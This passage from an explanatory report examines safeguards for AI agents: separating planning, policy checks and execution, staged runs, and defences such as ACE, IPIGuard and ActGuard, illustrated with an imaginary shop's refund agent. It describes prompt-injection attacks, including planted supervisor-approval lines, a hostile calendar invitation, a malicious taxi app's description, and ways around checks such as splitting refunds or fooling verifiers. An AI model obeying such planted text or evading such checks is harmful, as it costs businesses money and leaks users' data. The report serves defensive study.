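# Separating planning and policy from execution in governed AI agents: the case for and against staging without live action

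## Planning, policy and execution in an agent system

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that search a database, edit a file, send a message or pay out money. The model requests a tool by writing structured text, known as a tool call. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result, and the model may then call more tools, as many times as the task needs. Because tool calls can change things outside the model, an agent can mistakenly move money or delete data before anyone has read what the model wrote.

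One proposed safeguard splits the agent into parts. A planning layer turns the task into proposed actions but has no power to carry them out. Each proposal is checked against a policy, a set of written rules about which actions an agent may take, for whom and under what conditions. An execution layer holds the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and carries out the actions. Once these parts are separate, an operator can also run planning and policy with execution switched off. The agent then produces a plan and the policy check approves or rejects it, but nothing changes in any real system. This report calls that staged execution. Whether it is worthwhile depends on several separate claims that are easy to confuse.

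### The ordinary loop

The usual agent design does not separate planning and policy from execution. It follows the loop set out in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes as canonical for agents steered by prompts. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning about what to do next, and then an action. The software runs the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the text the model reads before its next thought. The cycle repeats until the model writes an action that ends the task.

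Yao and colleagues put this formally. At step *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the running record of what it has observed and done, and it picks its next action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the whole of language. A choice from *L* is a thought. It has no effect on the outside world and only lengthens the context. A choice from *A* goes out to the environment and brings back an observation. (Yao and colleagues follow reinforcement learning in using "policy" for whatever maps a context to the next action. The word has its everyday meaning of written rules here.)

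Planning and acting are therefore one process. The plan is spread across thoughts interleaved with the actions, and the model may revise it after every result, so no complete plan exists before the first action.

Designers had a reason to combine reasoning and action in one loop. Yao and colleagues compared such a loop with reasoning alone, using the same model. On Fever, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, the loop scored 60.9% and reasoning alone 56.3%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more Wikipedia passages, the loop scored slightly lower, at 27.4% against 29.4%. The kinds of failure differed more than the scores. In a hand-labelled sample from HotpotQA, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of the loop's. But 47% of the loop's failures were reasoning errors, a category that includes getting stuck repeating earlier steps.

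*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the interleaving explains ReAct's success. In its experiments, success on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based game, depended on close similarity between the task and the worked examples in the prompt, and small changes to those examples, such as synonyms, could reduce performance. Both works concern models that learned the loop from a handful of examples in a prompt. Hu and colleagues describe a later shift towards training tool use into the model itself, so neither result settles how much a current agent gains from replanning after each observation. The size of that gain matters because a designer gives it up by fixing the plan early.

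The original experiments also carried little risk. On the two Wikipedia tests, the model could only search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer, and none of these actions changed anything. With a payment tool in the set *A*, the same loop could spend money.

### A refund agent

An imaginary online shop has a support agent that can read a customer's message, look up the order, issue a refund and send a reply. The shop lets the agent refund up to $100 on its own, requires a person to approve any larger refund, and limits each customer to $300 in refunds in a week.

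The $100 threshold follows an example that Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, gives in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*. The weekly cap is an addition to his example. It makes the case harder because a gate can apply the $100 rule by reading one number in one tool call, but needs a record of earlier refunds to enforce the cap. Four $80 refunds to one customer in a week would each fall under the threshold, yet the fourth would bring the total to $320.

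Suppose the shop writes its rules into the agent's prompt and does nothing else. Basu notes that such a rule "remains an instruction", which the model may or may not follow. The model may misread an order or lose count of earlier refunds, or someone may deliberately mislead it. In a prompt injection, someone places text in data that an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. For example, a customer's message might contain a line, addressed to the agent, stating that a supervisor has already approved a $900 refund. In the loop that Yao and colleagues define, that line is another observation in the same context as the shop's rules, and nothing in the loop's structure ranks those rules above the customer's text.

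### Output, decision and action

The model first outputs text requesting an $80 refund for a customer. A person or component then decides that the shop will grant the request. The only action comes last, when software that holds the shop's payment credentials sends the instruction to the bank and money moves.

The ordinary agent loop has no separate step for deciding whether a proposed action should run. If the model's text has the right format, the software runs it, so the formatting check is in effect the decision. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) calls this "direct execution authority" and treats it as the central fault in current agent designs. In its example from cloud computing, an agent that has misjudged its situation issues a valid command to shut down a machine that is actually a critical database node. The paper proposes that models produce proposals with a stated justification,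 and that a separate function approve or reject each one. This function, *E*(*i*, *s*, *P*), takes the proposal *i*, the true state of the system *s* and the set of policies *P*, and returns 1 or 0. If it returns 1, the execution layer translates the proposal into a real command. Otherwise, nothing happens.

In that scheme, the ruling depends on whether the proposal complies with policy and whether it fits its own justification. The check also uses fuller information than the model has, because He and Yu remove identifying details, such as network addresses, from the model's input and restore them only after approval. In the shop, the equivalent would be a check based directly on the payment ledger instead of the agent's summary of it.

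*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also distinguishes model output, agent decision and agent action, and presents these terms as its own working vocabulary. The field has no settled terms for the distinction. It is useful when something goes wrong, because each of the three can fail while the other two are sound. The model can request a refund of $80 for an order that cost $30. The check can approve a fourth refund because its ledger is out of date. Or an $80 request and its approval can both be correct, and the payment software can send the money twice after a network error. An operator who logs only the final payment cannot tell which of the three failed.

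### Older versions of the idea

Computer security researchers reached a similar position half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried mainly about a malicious user with a legitimate account. A barrier around the machine would not stop someone who already had access, so the protection had to be in whatever controls program execution. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user running it may do.

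Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The report then assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, which broke the second requirement. Counting the whole operating system as the mechanism broke the third, because nobody could completely analyse its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The panel also held that teams trying to break into a system can find flaws, but if they find none, the system's security remains unknown.

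The requirements carry over to agents almost unchanged. He and Yu's formal guarantees, for instance, rely on Anderson's second requirement, since they assume that every change to the system passes through their execution function. The form of the rules carries over less well. Anderson's panel pictured a table with users down the side, resources along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. A cell can record that the agent may issue refunds, but it cannot distinguish an $80 refund from an $800 one, or the third refund of the week from the fourth. Darapaneni and colleagues describe this gap by contrasting access control, which governs what data a system can reach, with action control, which governs what it may do at the moment it acts.

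A second ancestor is the operating system Hydra. In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues described the kernel (the privileged core of the system) they had designed for a multiprocessor machine at Carnegie-Mellon University. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA* (Levin, Cohen and colleagues, 1975) explains the kernel's governing principle. The kernel supplied mechanisms for scheduling programs, managing memory and protecting data, while software outside it set the policies for using them. The kernel itself made only the decisions needed to share physical resources fairly when requests conflicted. People could therefore change a policy without rebuilding the kernel. A shop gets the same benefit if it can raise its threshold from $100 to $150 by editing one line of policy, without changing the gate. Unlike Hydra, which let ordinary user programs write policy, an agent system cannot let the agent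 edit its own refund limit, because the limit would no longer constrain it.

The third source of the idea is networking, which also supplied the current vocabulary. In a network, the data plane forwards traffic and the control plane determines where it should go. *SDN* (Haleplidis, 2015), a reference document on software-defined networking, credits the separation of the two planes with faster innovation in both.

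Writers on agents use "control plane" for two things. He and Yu use it for a gate in the path of each action, between a model's proposal and the system that the proposal would change. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* uses it for an administrative layer that registers a fleet of agents, routes work to them, updates their versions and monitors their performance. The two can overlap, since IBM's description also includes applying policies before actions run. But a company could have a registry and dashboards and still have no way to stop a $900 refund. Here, "control plane" means the gate and the rules, approvals and records that serve it. The enforcement point is the place in an action's path where something can still stop it.

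### Three degrees of separation

Designers can pull planning and execution apart by different amounts, and arguments for one arrangement do not automatically support another.

The smallest change keeps the agent's loop and adds a check before each action. When the support agent proposes an $80 refund, the check compares the proposal with the rules and the customer's total for the week, then releases it or holds it for a person. The agent reads the outcome and continues, still free to replan. Because the check evaluates one action at a time, it may stop a bad sequence only after the earlier steps have been carried out.

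A plan-then-execute design goes further by making the agent commit to its full list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, so the check can cover the whole list. If the list included four $80 refunds to one customer, which together exceed the weekly cap, it would fail the check before any money was sent. Hu and colleagues classify "decoupled planning and execution" as a separate family from the interleaved loop. They note that ReWOO, an early member, separated the two to reduce interaction overhead, so safety was not the only reason to build agents this way.

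Staged execution removes live action altogether. In a simulated run, the agent issues refunds in a copy of the payment system. In a shadow run, the agent works on real customer messages as they come in and the software records what it would have refunded, while human staff handle the actual cases. With a per-action check or a pre-approved plan, approval releases a real payment, so the check can stop a harmful payment before it is made. Approval in a staged run releases no payment, so the run's value lies in what the operator learns from it about later runs with real payments.

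An operator can combine all of these. The shop could require fixed plans, run the agent in shadow mode for a month, and keep the gate on every refund afterwards.

### The argument as six premises

The case for keeping planning, policy and execution separate, and for staging an agent before it acts, rests on six claims.

1. Harm comes from actions, so a decision can come before the harm. A thought about a refund costs the shop nothing, and neither does a proposal. There is an interval between the model's output and the payment, and a check fits into it.

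2. An agent can state its plan fully enough for someone to judge it in advance. "Resolve the complaint fairly" gives a check nothing to work on. A customer number, an order number and an amount do.

3. Written rules can judge the plan reliably. They must catch the refund that breaks the cap, let through the ordinary one, and do both on cases that their author never imagined.

4. Only approved actions will run. If the check approves $80 to one customer, then $80 goes to that customer, once, and no other route to the payment system exists.

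5. Staged behaviour is evidence about live behaviour. An agent that kept to the refund rules through a month of shadow running will, with some stated confidence, keep to them when its refunds are real.

6. The gain outweighs the lost flexibility and the delay. An automatic check may cost very little time: He and Yu report a median of 12.4 milliseconds in their cloud prototype. A human approval takes as long as the human takes, a month in shadow costs a month, and a fixed plan cannot respond to what the agent finds along the way.

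It is possible to accept some of these premises and reject others. Someone who accepts the first four but doubts the fifth has good reason to install a gate and much less reason to delay launch for a staged trial. Someone who doubts the third, because they think no rulebook captures what a good refund is, might still want the shadow run, with experienced staff reviewing the proposals instead of checking them against rules. The fourth matters most once the agent goes live, because if staging is sealed, an unapproved route cannot reach a live payment during it.

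## Fixing the plan before anything runs

The second premise requires a plan that someone can judge before the agent acts. The ordinary loop never produces one, but a plan-then-execute agent does. It commits to its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted data, and the software then runs only that list. Security researchers developed the idea mainly as a defence against prompt injection.

### A list of calls

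*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains the pattern with an assistant that can access a user's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. From that request alone, the model can write down two calls, first one to read today's calendar and then one to send an email to John Doe's address. It leaves the body of the email blank because it has not seen the calendar yet. The software runs the first call, the model fills in the body from the result, and the software runs the second call.

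Suppose a stranger sends the user a meeting invitation whose description instructs the assistant to forward the user's inbox to an outside address. In the ordinary loop, the model reads that text while still deciding what to do, and may add a call that does this. Under plan-then-execute, the model has already fixed its list of calls before it reads the invitation. The list has no call that reads the inbox, and its only outgoing email goes to John Doe. The planted text can still change what that email says, because the model writes the body after reading the calendar. John Doe might receive a false schedule or a link to a malicious page.

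Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this protection as a form of control-flow integrity. A program's control flow is the sequence of steps it runs. An attacker who controls the calendar cannot alter that sequence but can still influence the values that pass from one step to the next. The pattern also does not protect against malicious text in the user's own request, such as text the user pasted from a website.

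The refund agent is more exposed than the calendar assistant. Its plan would be to read the customer's message, look up the order, issue a refund and send a reply. A line planted in the message cannot add a second refund. But the plan leaves the amount blank, as the calendar assistant's plan did with the email body, and the model fills it in after reading the message. If the planted line states that a supervisor has approved $900, the model may write 900. The blank also makes the plan harder to judge in advance, because a check that runs before the agent starts has no amount to compare with the $100 threshold.

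### A program in place of a list

Code-then-execute generalises the pattern by having the agent write a short program. In the calendar example, the program reads the calendar, passes the entries to another model to format, and emails the result to John Doe. The formatting model has no tools, so text planted in the calendar can only make it return bad text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can still manipulate the content of the email.

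A program can also contain branches and limits, which a plain list cannot. The shop's agent might write this:

```
message = read_message(ticket)
order   = look_up_order(ticket)
amount  = assess_refund(message, order)
if amount > 100:
    ask_staff(ticket, amount)
elif amount > 0:
    issue_refund(order, amount)
send_reply(ticket)
```

Here `assess_refund` is a model without tools that returns a number. Someone reading the program before it runs does not know the amount, but can see that no path pays out more than $100 without asking staff, and that one run issues at most one refund. This largely but not fully satisfies the second premise. The assessing model might return 90 for an order that deserves nothing, and the program ignores the $300 weekly cap because the planner did not include a step to look up the customer's earlier refunds. Catching either mistake requires a rule check on the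 refund itself.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply one or both of these patterns to only four of the ten applications they consider: a file assistant, a database agent, an email and calendar assistant, and a booking assistant. For a customer-service chatbot, they prefer tighter designs, including one in which the model only picks from a menu of predefined actions and never sees the results. They argue that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so designers should restrict what each agent can do.

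### Planning without seeing the tools

A model normally reads descriptions of the available tools before it writes a plan, and someone else may have written those descriptions. In *ACE*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Li, Mallick and colleagues demonstrated the danger by attacking an earlier system called IsolateGPT, which runs each third-party app in isolation but lets its planner read the apps' descriptions of themselves.

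The attack used two taxi apps, a legitimate one called MetroHail and a malicious one called QuickRide. QuickRide's description contained an instruction to leave MetroHail out whenever someone asked for a fare. IsolateGPT's planner followed the instruction, so the user saw only QuickRide's price. The attack succeeded before any app had run, so planning early did not prevent it.

ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) divides planning into two stages. An abstract planner receives the user's request and, optionally, background from a fully trusted source, but no information about which apps the user has installed. It invents the functions it needs, specifying each one's name, description, and input and output types, and writes a program that calls them. For example, if asked to load a file and summarise it, the planner invents a document loader and a text summariser. The program is written in a restricted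 version of Python that allows if-statements and simple loops. It forbids direct file access, data structures that can change after creation, and code that generates code, because these would make the program harder to analyse.

A concrete planner then looks for an installed app to fill each invented role. It discards apps whose descriptions are too unlike the role's, then uses a model to check whether each remaining app fits the role. Because it checks each pair of app and role separately, QuickRide's description cannot affect the decision about MetroHail.

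The description can still affect the decision about QuickRide. A malicious app that describes itself plausibly may be chosen for the job it claims to do. Something close to this happened on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks, where ACE ran the attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. In one of them, the user had asked about the risks of investing in a new sector, and the attacker's market analysis tool fitted the request. Li and colleagues do not count these as security violations, since the injected text played no part in the choice. That is fair when judging prompt injection, but an operator still has to decide which apps should be installed, because ACE does not make that decision.

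### Checking where information can go

Once each role has an app, ACE checks the whole program for leaks before running any of it. The check uses labels, which are sets of categories such as medical (M), financial (F) and personal (P). Label *a* may flow into label *b*, written *a* ⊑ *b*, if every category in *a* is also in *b*. Combining data labelled *a* with data labelled *b* produces data labelled *a* ⊔ *b*, which contains the categories of both. An ordering in which any two labels can combine this way is called a lattice.

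Every app has a fixed label, which acts as its clearance. When the program passes inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ to an app *f*, the check requires that

label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ) ⊑ label(*f*).

It then gives the app's output the label of *f*. This is deliberately pessimistic, because an app may have added anything it has clearance to see to its output.

Li and colleagues illustrate the check with a two-line program that loads the user's bank details and emails them. The bank app has the label {F} and the email app has {P}. Suppose the user's request contains nothing sensitive. After the first line, the variable holding the bank details has the label {F}. The second line passes it to the email app, which requires {F} ⊑ {P}. Since F is not in {P}, ACE rejects the program. It would have passed with an email app cleared for {F, P}. If no choice of installed apps satisfies the rules, ACE stops with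 an error before anything runs, so the bank details never leave the bank app.

Loops and branches need more careful checking. A loop might send the contents of a variable over the network and then load bank details into that variable. The first pass sends an empty string and the second sends the bank details, but reading the lines once from top to bottom would miss this. ACE catches it by following the labels round the loop until they stop changing. A branch can leak information about a secret without copying any of it. For example, if a program writes 0 when a secret begins with 0 and writes 1 otherwise, the output reveals whether the secret begins with 0. ACE therefore treats a branch's condition as an input to every line inside the branch.

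The label check covers some of what control-flow integrity leaves open. It can keep bank details out of John Doe's email, though it cannot ensure that the email is truthful. But the labels belong to apps, so an email app with financial clearance may send the same details to the user's accountant or to a stranger. An $80 refund also carries the same label as a $900 refund. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Li and colleagues note that the analysis will not detect a leak from a source that the user has failed to label properly. In the published version, they also acknowledge that Python's behaviour is too complex for them to formally guarantee that the privacy check is sound.

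### How ACE performed

To execute an approved program, ACE runs each app in its own container with only the permissions it needs. A trusted orchestrator carries messages between the containers and checks that every output has the declared type. When Li and colleagues repeated their taxi attacks against ACE, QuickRide returned a sentence telling the system to report an inflated fare for MetroHail. The program expected a number, so QuickRide's entry became a type error, and the user still received MetroHail's correct fare. A false number from QuickRide would have passed the type check.

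The preprint states that no app's output ever enters a model's prompt. The published paper claims only that no model uses the outputs to decide which steps to run. This narrower claim fits the paper's own example better, since a text summariser may well be a language model that has to read the document. Either way, an app's output cannot lengthen or redirect the program.

The main security test was InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an app's response to the user's request contains an instruction to call an attacker's app. ACE never called the attacker's app in any of the 1,054 cases, with any model tried. That result was almost inevitable because ACE had completed its program before the response arrived. The result is also narrow, because the test checked only whether the attacker's app ran and would have counted a corrupted email body or an inflated refund as safe.

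On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues measured utility as the share of cases in which ACE called the app the task needed and ran without error. With GPT-4o as the abstract planner and o3-mini matching apps to roles, utility was 85.3%. GPT-4o in both positions reached 83.6%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60.7% and Qwen-2.5-72B 60.2%. Claude failed mostly in reaching the right app, and Qwen mostly in running it. Claude's plans led to the right app in only 66.6% of cases, but 91.2% of those ran without error. Qwen's led to the right app in 87.9% of cases, but only 68.5% of those ran without error. These models are now much weaker than the best available, and a newer planner might make fewer of both mistakes.

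The utility figures also changed between two versions of the same system, while the count of successful attacks stayed at zero. In the preprint, Li and colleagues had reported 75.2% for the mixed pair and, among single models, 67.8% for Qwen, 66.7% for Claude and 47.2% for GPT-4o. The order of the single models was reversed in the later version. Prompts and other implementation details apparently have a large effect on whether a fixed plan works, but almost none on whether it resists this kind of attack.

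InjecAgent does not test whether the final answer is correct, so Li and colleagues also used a LangChain benchmark with multi-step tasks. On its hardest part, questions about a small database, ACE answered 85.7% correctly with GPT-4.1 and 81.0% with GPT-4o. One question was whether Bob and Alice live in the same city. The program looked up each name, found each person's location and the city for that location, and compared the two cities. It also had a branch for when Bob was not in the database.

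If the database contained several Bobs, however, the program would take the first on the list, because that choice was fixed before it ran. An agent running the ordinary loop could notice the ambiguity and ask the user which Bob they meant. Fixing the plan in advance also rules out tasks in which free text determines what kind of action to take, such as "read my to-do list and do what it says". A planner could write a branch for each kind of item it expects, but the program would not handle any other kind.

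### When the next step depends on the last

The main objection to fixing a plan early is that much ordinary work is like the to-do list. An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGUARD*, break this objection into three difficulties and reply to each. They tested their replies on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software, workplace chat, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted an instruction.

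An unknown argument, like the blank body of the email to John Doe, is the easiest difficulty to handle. IPIGuard's planner marks such values as unknown and lays the plan out as a dependency graph. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one call to another means that the later call needs the earlier one's result. The software runs the calls in an order that respects the arrows, and a model fills in each unknown value once the results it depends on have arrived. Unlike in ACE, the model that fills in the values reads raw tool output, so an attacker who controls that output has a chance to influence those values.

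A static plan also fails when the agent discovers that it needs more information. For example, an agent asked to publish employees' hobbies might open an inbox and find that it also has to consult a web page. IPIGuard separates tools that retrieve information from tools that change something, and lets the model add calls during the run only to the first kind.

A fixed plan can still fail when the user's task and the attacker's overlap. If the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, the plan already contains a payment, so an injected instruction to pay someone else only has to change the recipient. An and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore such instructions is unreliable, because developers train models to follow instructions. IPIGuard therefore has the model respond to any instruction it finds by proposing a separate call. The software returns a made-up confirmation without running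 that call, so the injected instruction appears complete and the model goes back to filling in the real payment from the user's request.

An and colleagues switched the last two mechanisms on and off, using GPT-4o-mini and the most effective of the four attacks they tried. With no defence, the agent completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack and 49.92% under attack, and 27.19% of the attacks succeeded.

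| Fake calls | Added read-only calls | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 52.58% | 42.13% | 3.18% |
| Off | On | 64.95% | 52.46% | 4.77% |
| On | Off | 51.55% | 49.76% | 0.32% |
| On | On | 69.07% | 57.07% | 0.64% |

The rigid plan in the top row cut successful attacks from 27.19% to 3.18%, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell by about 15 percentage points. Allowing extra reading recovered nearly all of that loss. With fake calls on, the extra reading also raised the number of successful attacks from two to four out of 629. (An and colleagues give 67.01% elsewhere for the full system's performance without an attack, a difference of two tasks.) The defence roughly doubled the time per task, from 7.13 to 13.88 seconds.

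These numbers are good, but each reply also helps the attacker in some way. An and colleagues attribute the attacker's extra successes to harmless acts that the benchmark counts as attacks, such as visiting a website the attacker has named. But such a visit can do harm, because the address requested can carry information, such as a customer's name, to whoever runs the site. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list leaks through links among the risks a secure design has to prevent. The shop could avoid these leaks by letting its agent add lookups only in the order database.

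The fake call has a different weakness in that it works only if the model is fooled by it, and An and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails. All four attacks in the main results also predate the defence, so the results do not show how well it works against an attacker who writes an instruction with the fake call in mind. An and colleagues consider overlap less of a threat in practice because attackers seldom know what a user will ask for. That does not hold for the shop, where anyone who writes to the support agent can guess that its plan includes a refund.

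IPIGuard doesn't solve the to-do list problem either. An and colleagues argue that users should not tell an agent to take actions that a document specifies, since injected text in the document would then look like part of the task. They attribute IPIGuard's slightly lower score on office tasks to its caution in these cases. The argument is sound on security grounds, but the shop would struggle to follow it because acting on what customers write is the agent's job. The shop can only narrow that job, for example by letting a customer's message influence the amount of a refund but never its recipient.

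### Predicting one step at a time

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed plan altogether. Its agent keeps the ordinary loop, but whenever it chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it expects to use next. At the following step, the software compares the tool the agent proposes with that list. A tool that isn't on the list triggers an investigation, but the action can still go ahead.

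The investigation looks for the passage of earlier tool output that caused the surprise. ActGuard splits the outputs into short passages and selects those most relevant to the proposed action. It then blanks them out one at a time to see how the odds change. Let *f* be the proposed tool, *r* the most likely tool on the predicted list, *H* the agent's history and *H*∖*s* the same history without passage *s*. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of tool names, the passage's score is

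Δ(*s*) = log [*P*(*f* | *H*) / *P*(*f* | *H*∖*s*)] − log [*P*(*r* | *H*) / *P*(*r* | *H*∖*s*)].

Suppose the refund agent is expected to issue a refund but instead proposes to email a customer's file to an outside address. With a certain sentence in place, the model gives the email tool a probability of 0.6 and the refund tool 0.2. With the sentence blanked out, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7. The score is log (0.6/0.1) − log (0.2/0.7), or about 3.04 in natural logarithms. If the score is above zero, the sentence goes to another model, the verifier, which decides whether it is a planted instruction. If it is, ActGuard masks the sentence and has the agent choose again.

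When the proposed tool is on the list, ActGuard still checks the arguments. It searches earlier outputs for the source of values such as an address or a web link and sends what it finds to the verifier. This step mattered more than any other. On one part of the AgentDyn benchmark, attacks succeeded in 3.0% of cases with the full system and in 24.5% without the argument check. As in the calendar example, a defence that checks only which tools an agent calls will miss many attacks that change the values passed to those tools.

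AgentDyn suits this approach because its tasks are longer than AgentDojo's and some require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. Wang and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. Without a defence, the agent completed 35.36% of tasks under attack, and 51.07% of attacks succeeded. With ActGuard, it completed 47.50%, and 2.14% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite as an example of code-then-execute, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks. With DRIFT, which plans a trajectory and checks departures from it, the agent completed 19.11% of tasks, and 3.57% of attacks succeeded.

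Those comparisons come from the developers of a competing system, who may not have configured CaMeL as its own developers would. The score of zero could reflect a poor fit between CaMeL and the benchmark as well as a limit of fixed programs. The comparisons also omit IPIGuard, whose read-only additions partly address the same complaint. Wang and colleagues found that DRIFT performed about as well as ActGuard on AgentDojo's shorter tasks, which they attribute to the small number of steps an agent has to foresee. Planning ahead seems to hurt performance more as tasks get longer.

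### Plans compared with what agents go on to do

The same experiments give some indication of whether an agent that can change course does what it said it would. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of prediction, a short list of next tools and a plan for the whole task, with the actions that followed. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and no attack, the short list was reliable 72.20% of the time, while the whole-task plan matched the actual trajectory 16.10% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 65.89% and 10.17%. Under attack, whole-task plans never matched with any of the three models tested.

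The gap is less serious than it looks. A whole-task plan counts as correct only if every step is right. An agent that predicted each step correctly 72% of the time would get five in a row right about 19% of the time, if the steps were independent. A mismatch also does not prove that the plan would have failed, since different sequences of calls can complete the same task. The zero result under attack is ambiguous too, because an injection cannot reach a plan that the agent wrote before reading any untrusted data. The agent's behaviour may have moved away from the plan instead.

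The figures still matter to operators who rely on declared plans, because a plan that the agent is free to abandon is a poor guide to what it will do. ACE and IPIGuard avoid this problem by using software to enforce the plan, but the protection depends on how well the software does so. Li and colleagues admit, for example, that ACE's orchestrator cannot determine how far the program has progressed, so it cannot confirm that a requested call is the one due next.

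A plan's quality matters more when software enforces it, because the agent has fewer chances to recover from a bad one. An and colleagues report that using a stronger model only for planning improved IPIGuard's performance considerably and added little to the cost, since most of the cost comes from execution. A stronger matching model did not consistently help ACE. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini for matching raised utility slightly on InjecAgent but lowered accuracy on the database questions from 81.0% to 66.7%.

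ActGuard gains its flexibility by giving up any structural guarantee. ACE cannot call an unplanned app however persuasive the injected text is, whereas ActGuard allows any action if its verifier finds nothing malicious. That verifier is a language model reading text that the attacker may have written. When Wang and colleagues added instructions telling the verifier to classify the passage as benign, attacks succeeded no more often than before. Repeating the malicious text many times did not raise the success rate either, but it used up the agent's attempts and caused some tasks to fail.

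A subtler attack would target the agent's prediction of which tools it will use next. The agent makes this prediction after reading untrusted output, so text that steers its next action could also steer the prediction. An attacker might first plant text that presents emailing a customer's file as a normal next step, and only then supply the address. The email tool would already be on the list of expected tools, so only the argument check and the verifier could stop the attack. The two adaptive attacks that Wang and colleagues describe targeted the search for suspicious passages and the verifier, not the prediction.

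The fixed program looks like the better choice for the shop, because refund requests are short and repetitive, a planner can foresee most of their branches, and staff can handle the rest. A general office assistant would lose far more from a fixed program. Even the shop's program leaves the amount blank until the agent has read the customer's message, so part of the judgement has to happen during the run.

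## Judging a plan or an action against written rules

The third premise is that an agent's proposals can be reliably judged against written rules. At the shop, those proposals include the refund amount, which the fixed program leaves open until the run.

The easiest option is to put the rules in the model's prompt, but *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* gives evidence that this is unreliable for prohibitions. The experiment ran 4,416 trials with 12 models at six conversation lengths. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. The paper's explanation is that following a positive instruction leaves an example in the conversation for the model to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no trace. A refund limit is a prohibition, and a check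 outside the model applies it the same way at turn 16 as at turn 1.

### From proposal to verdict

He and Yu's approval function returns only 1 or 0. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, define one with more possible outcomes, for agents that make offers, issue refunds or call tools on a commercial platform. At step *t*, their layer (OCL) computes

*g*(*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *C*_obs) = (*y*ₜ, *d*ₜ′, *z*ₜ).

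The layer takes as inputs the history *h*, the state of the platform *s*, the proposed action *d* and the constraints visible to it, *C*_obs. It outputs a verdict *y*, the action *d*′ that the software will carry out, and an audit record *z*. Only *d*′ can change the platform. Shi and colleagues also define *C*_hid, the constraints that apply but are not visible to the layer. The layer cannot enforce these because they are not among its inputs.

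The layer can return four verdicts. *Approve* lets the proposed action run unchanged, *revise* replaces it with a different action, *block* stops it, and *escalate* holds it until a person or a more trusted process decides. The shop might approve an $80 refund, block a refund to a card that did not pay for the order, and escalate a $900 refund to staff. Revising is riskier than it looks. If planted text leads the agent to propose a $900 refund and the layer reduces it to the $100 limit, the shop pays $100 to someone who may be owed nothing.

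Operators can write the rules in an ordinary programming language, but a policy language makes them easier to read and analyse. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, the shop's two limits might look like this, with amounts in whole dollars:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount <= 100 &&
  context.refundedThisWeek + context.amount <= 300
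};
```

Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule matches. It returns only "allow" or "deny", so the surrounding software has to decide whether to block a denied request or refer it to staff. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the software must look up `refundedThisWeek` in the payment ledger and supply it with each request.

### One refund split into five

Suppose a customer asks for $450 and the agent proposes five refunds of $90. A check on the amount of each call alone passes all five, because each is under $100. The Cedar rule passes three and denies the fourth, which would bring the week's total to $360. By then the shop has paid out $270. A check on the whole plan adds up the five amounts and rejects the plan before the first payment, but only if the plan includes the amounts.

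The check on the plan still needs the ledger. If the customer writes in twice, the agent could produce two plans, each with two $90 refunds. Each plan would pass by itself, but together they would exceed the cap.

Splitting a refund into smaller amounts defeats all of these checks. The shop wants a person to approve any refund above $100, so a $180 refund should go to staff. But two $90 refunds satisfy both conditions of the Cedar rule, whether the software checks them one at a time or as a plan. The shop has to rewrite the rule so that the $100 limit applies to the total refunded on an order. A better gate would not help, because the gate already applies the rule as written.

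### What a monitor can enforce

The fourth $90 refund illustrates a general result. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when the next step would break a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. In these conditions, *P*(*σ*) means that the run *σ* complies with the rule.

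- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If *P*(*τ*) is false for the beginning *τ* of a run, then *P*(*τσ*) is false for every continuation *σ*.
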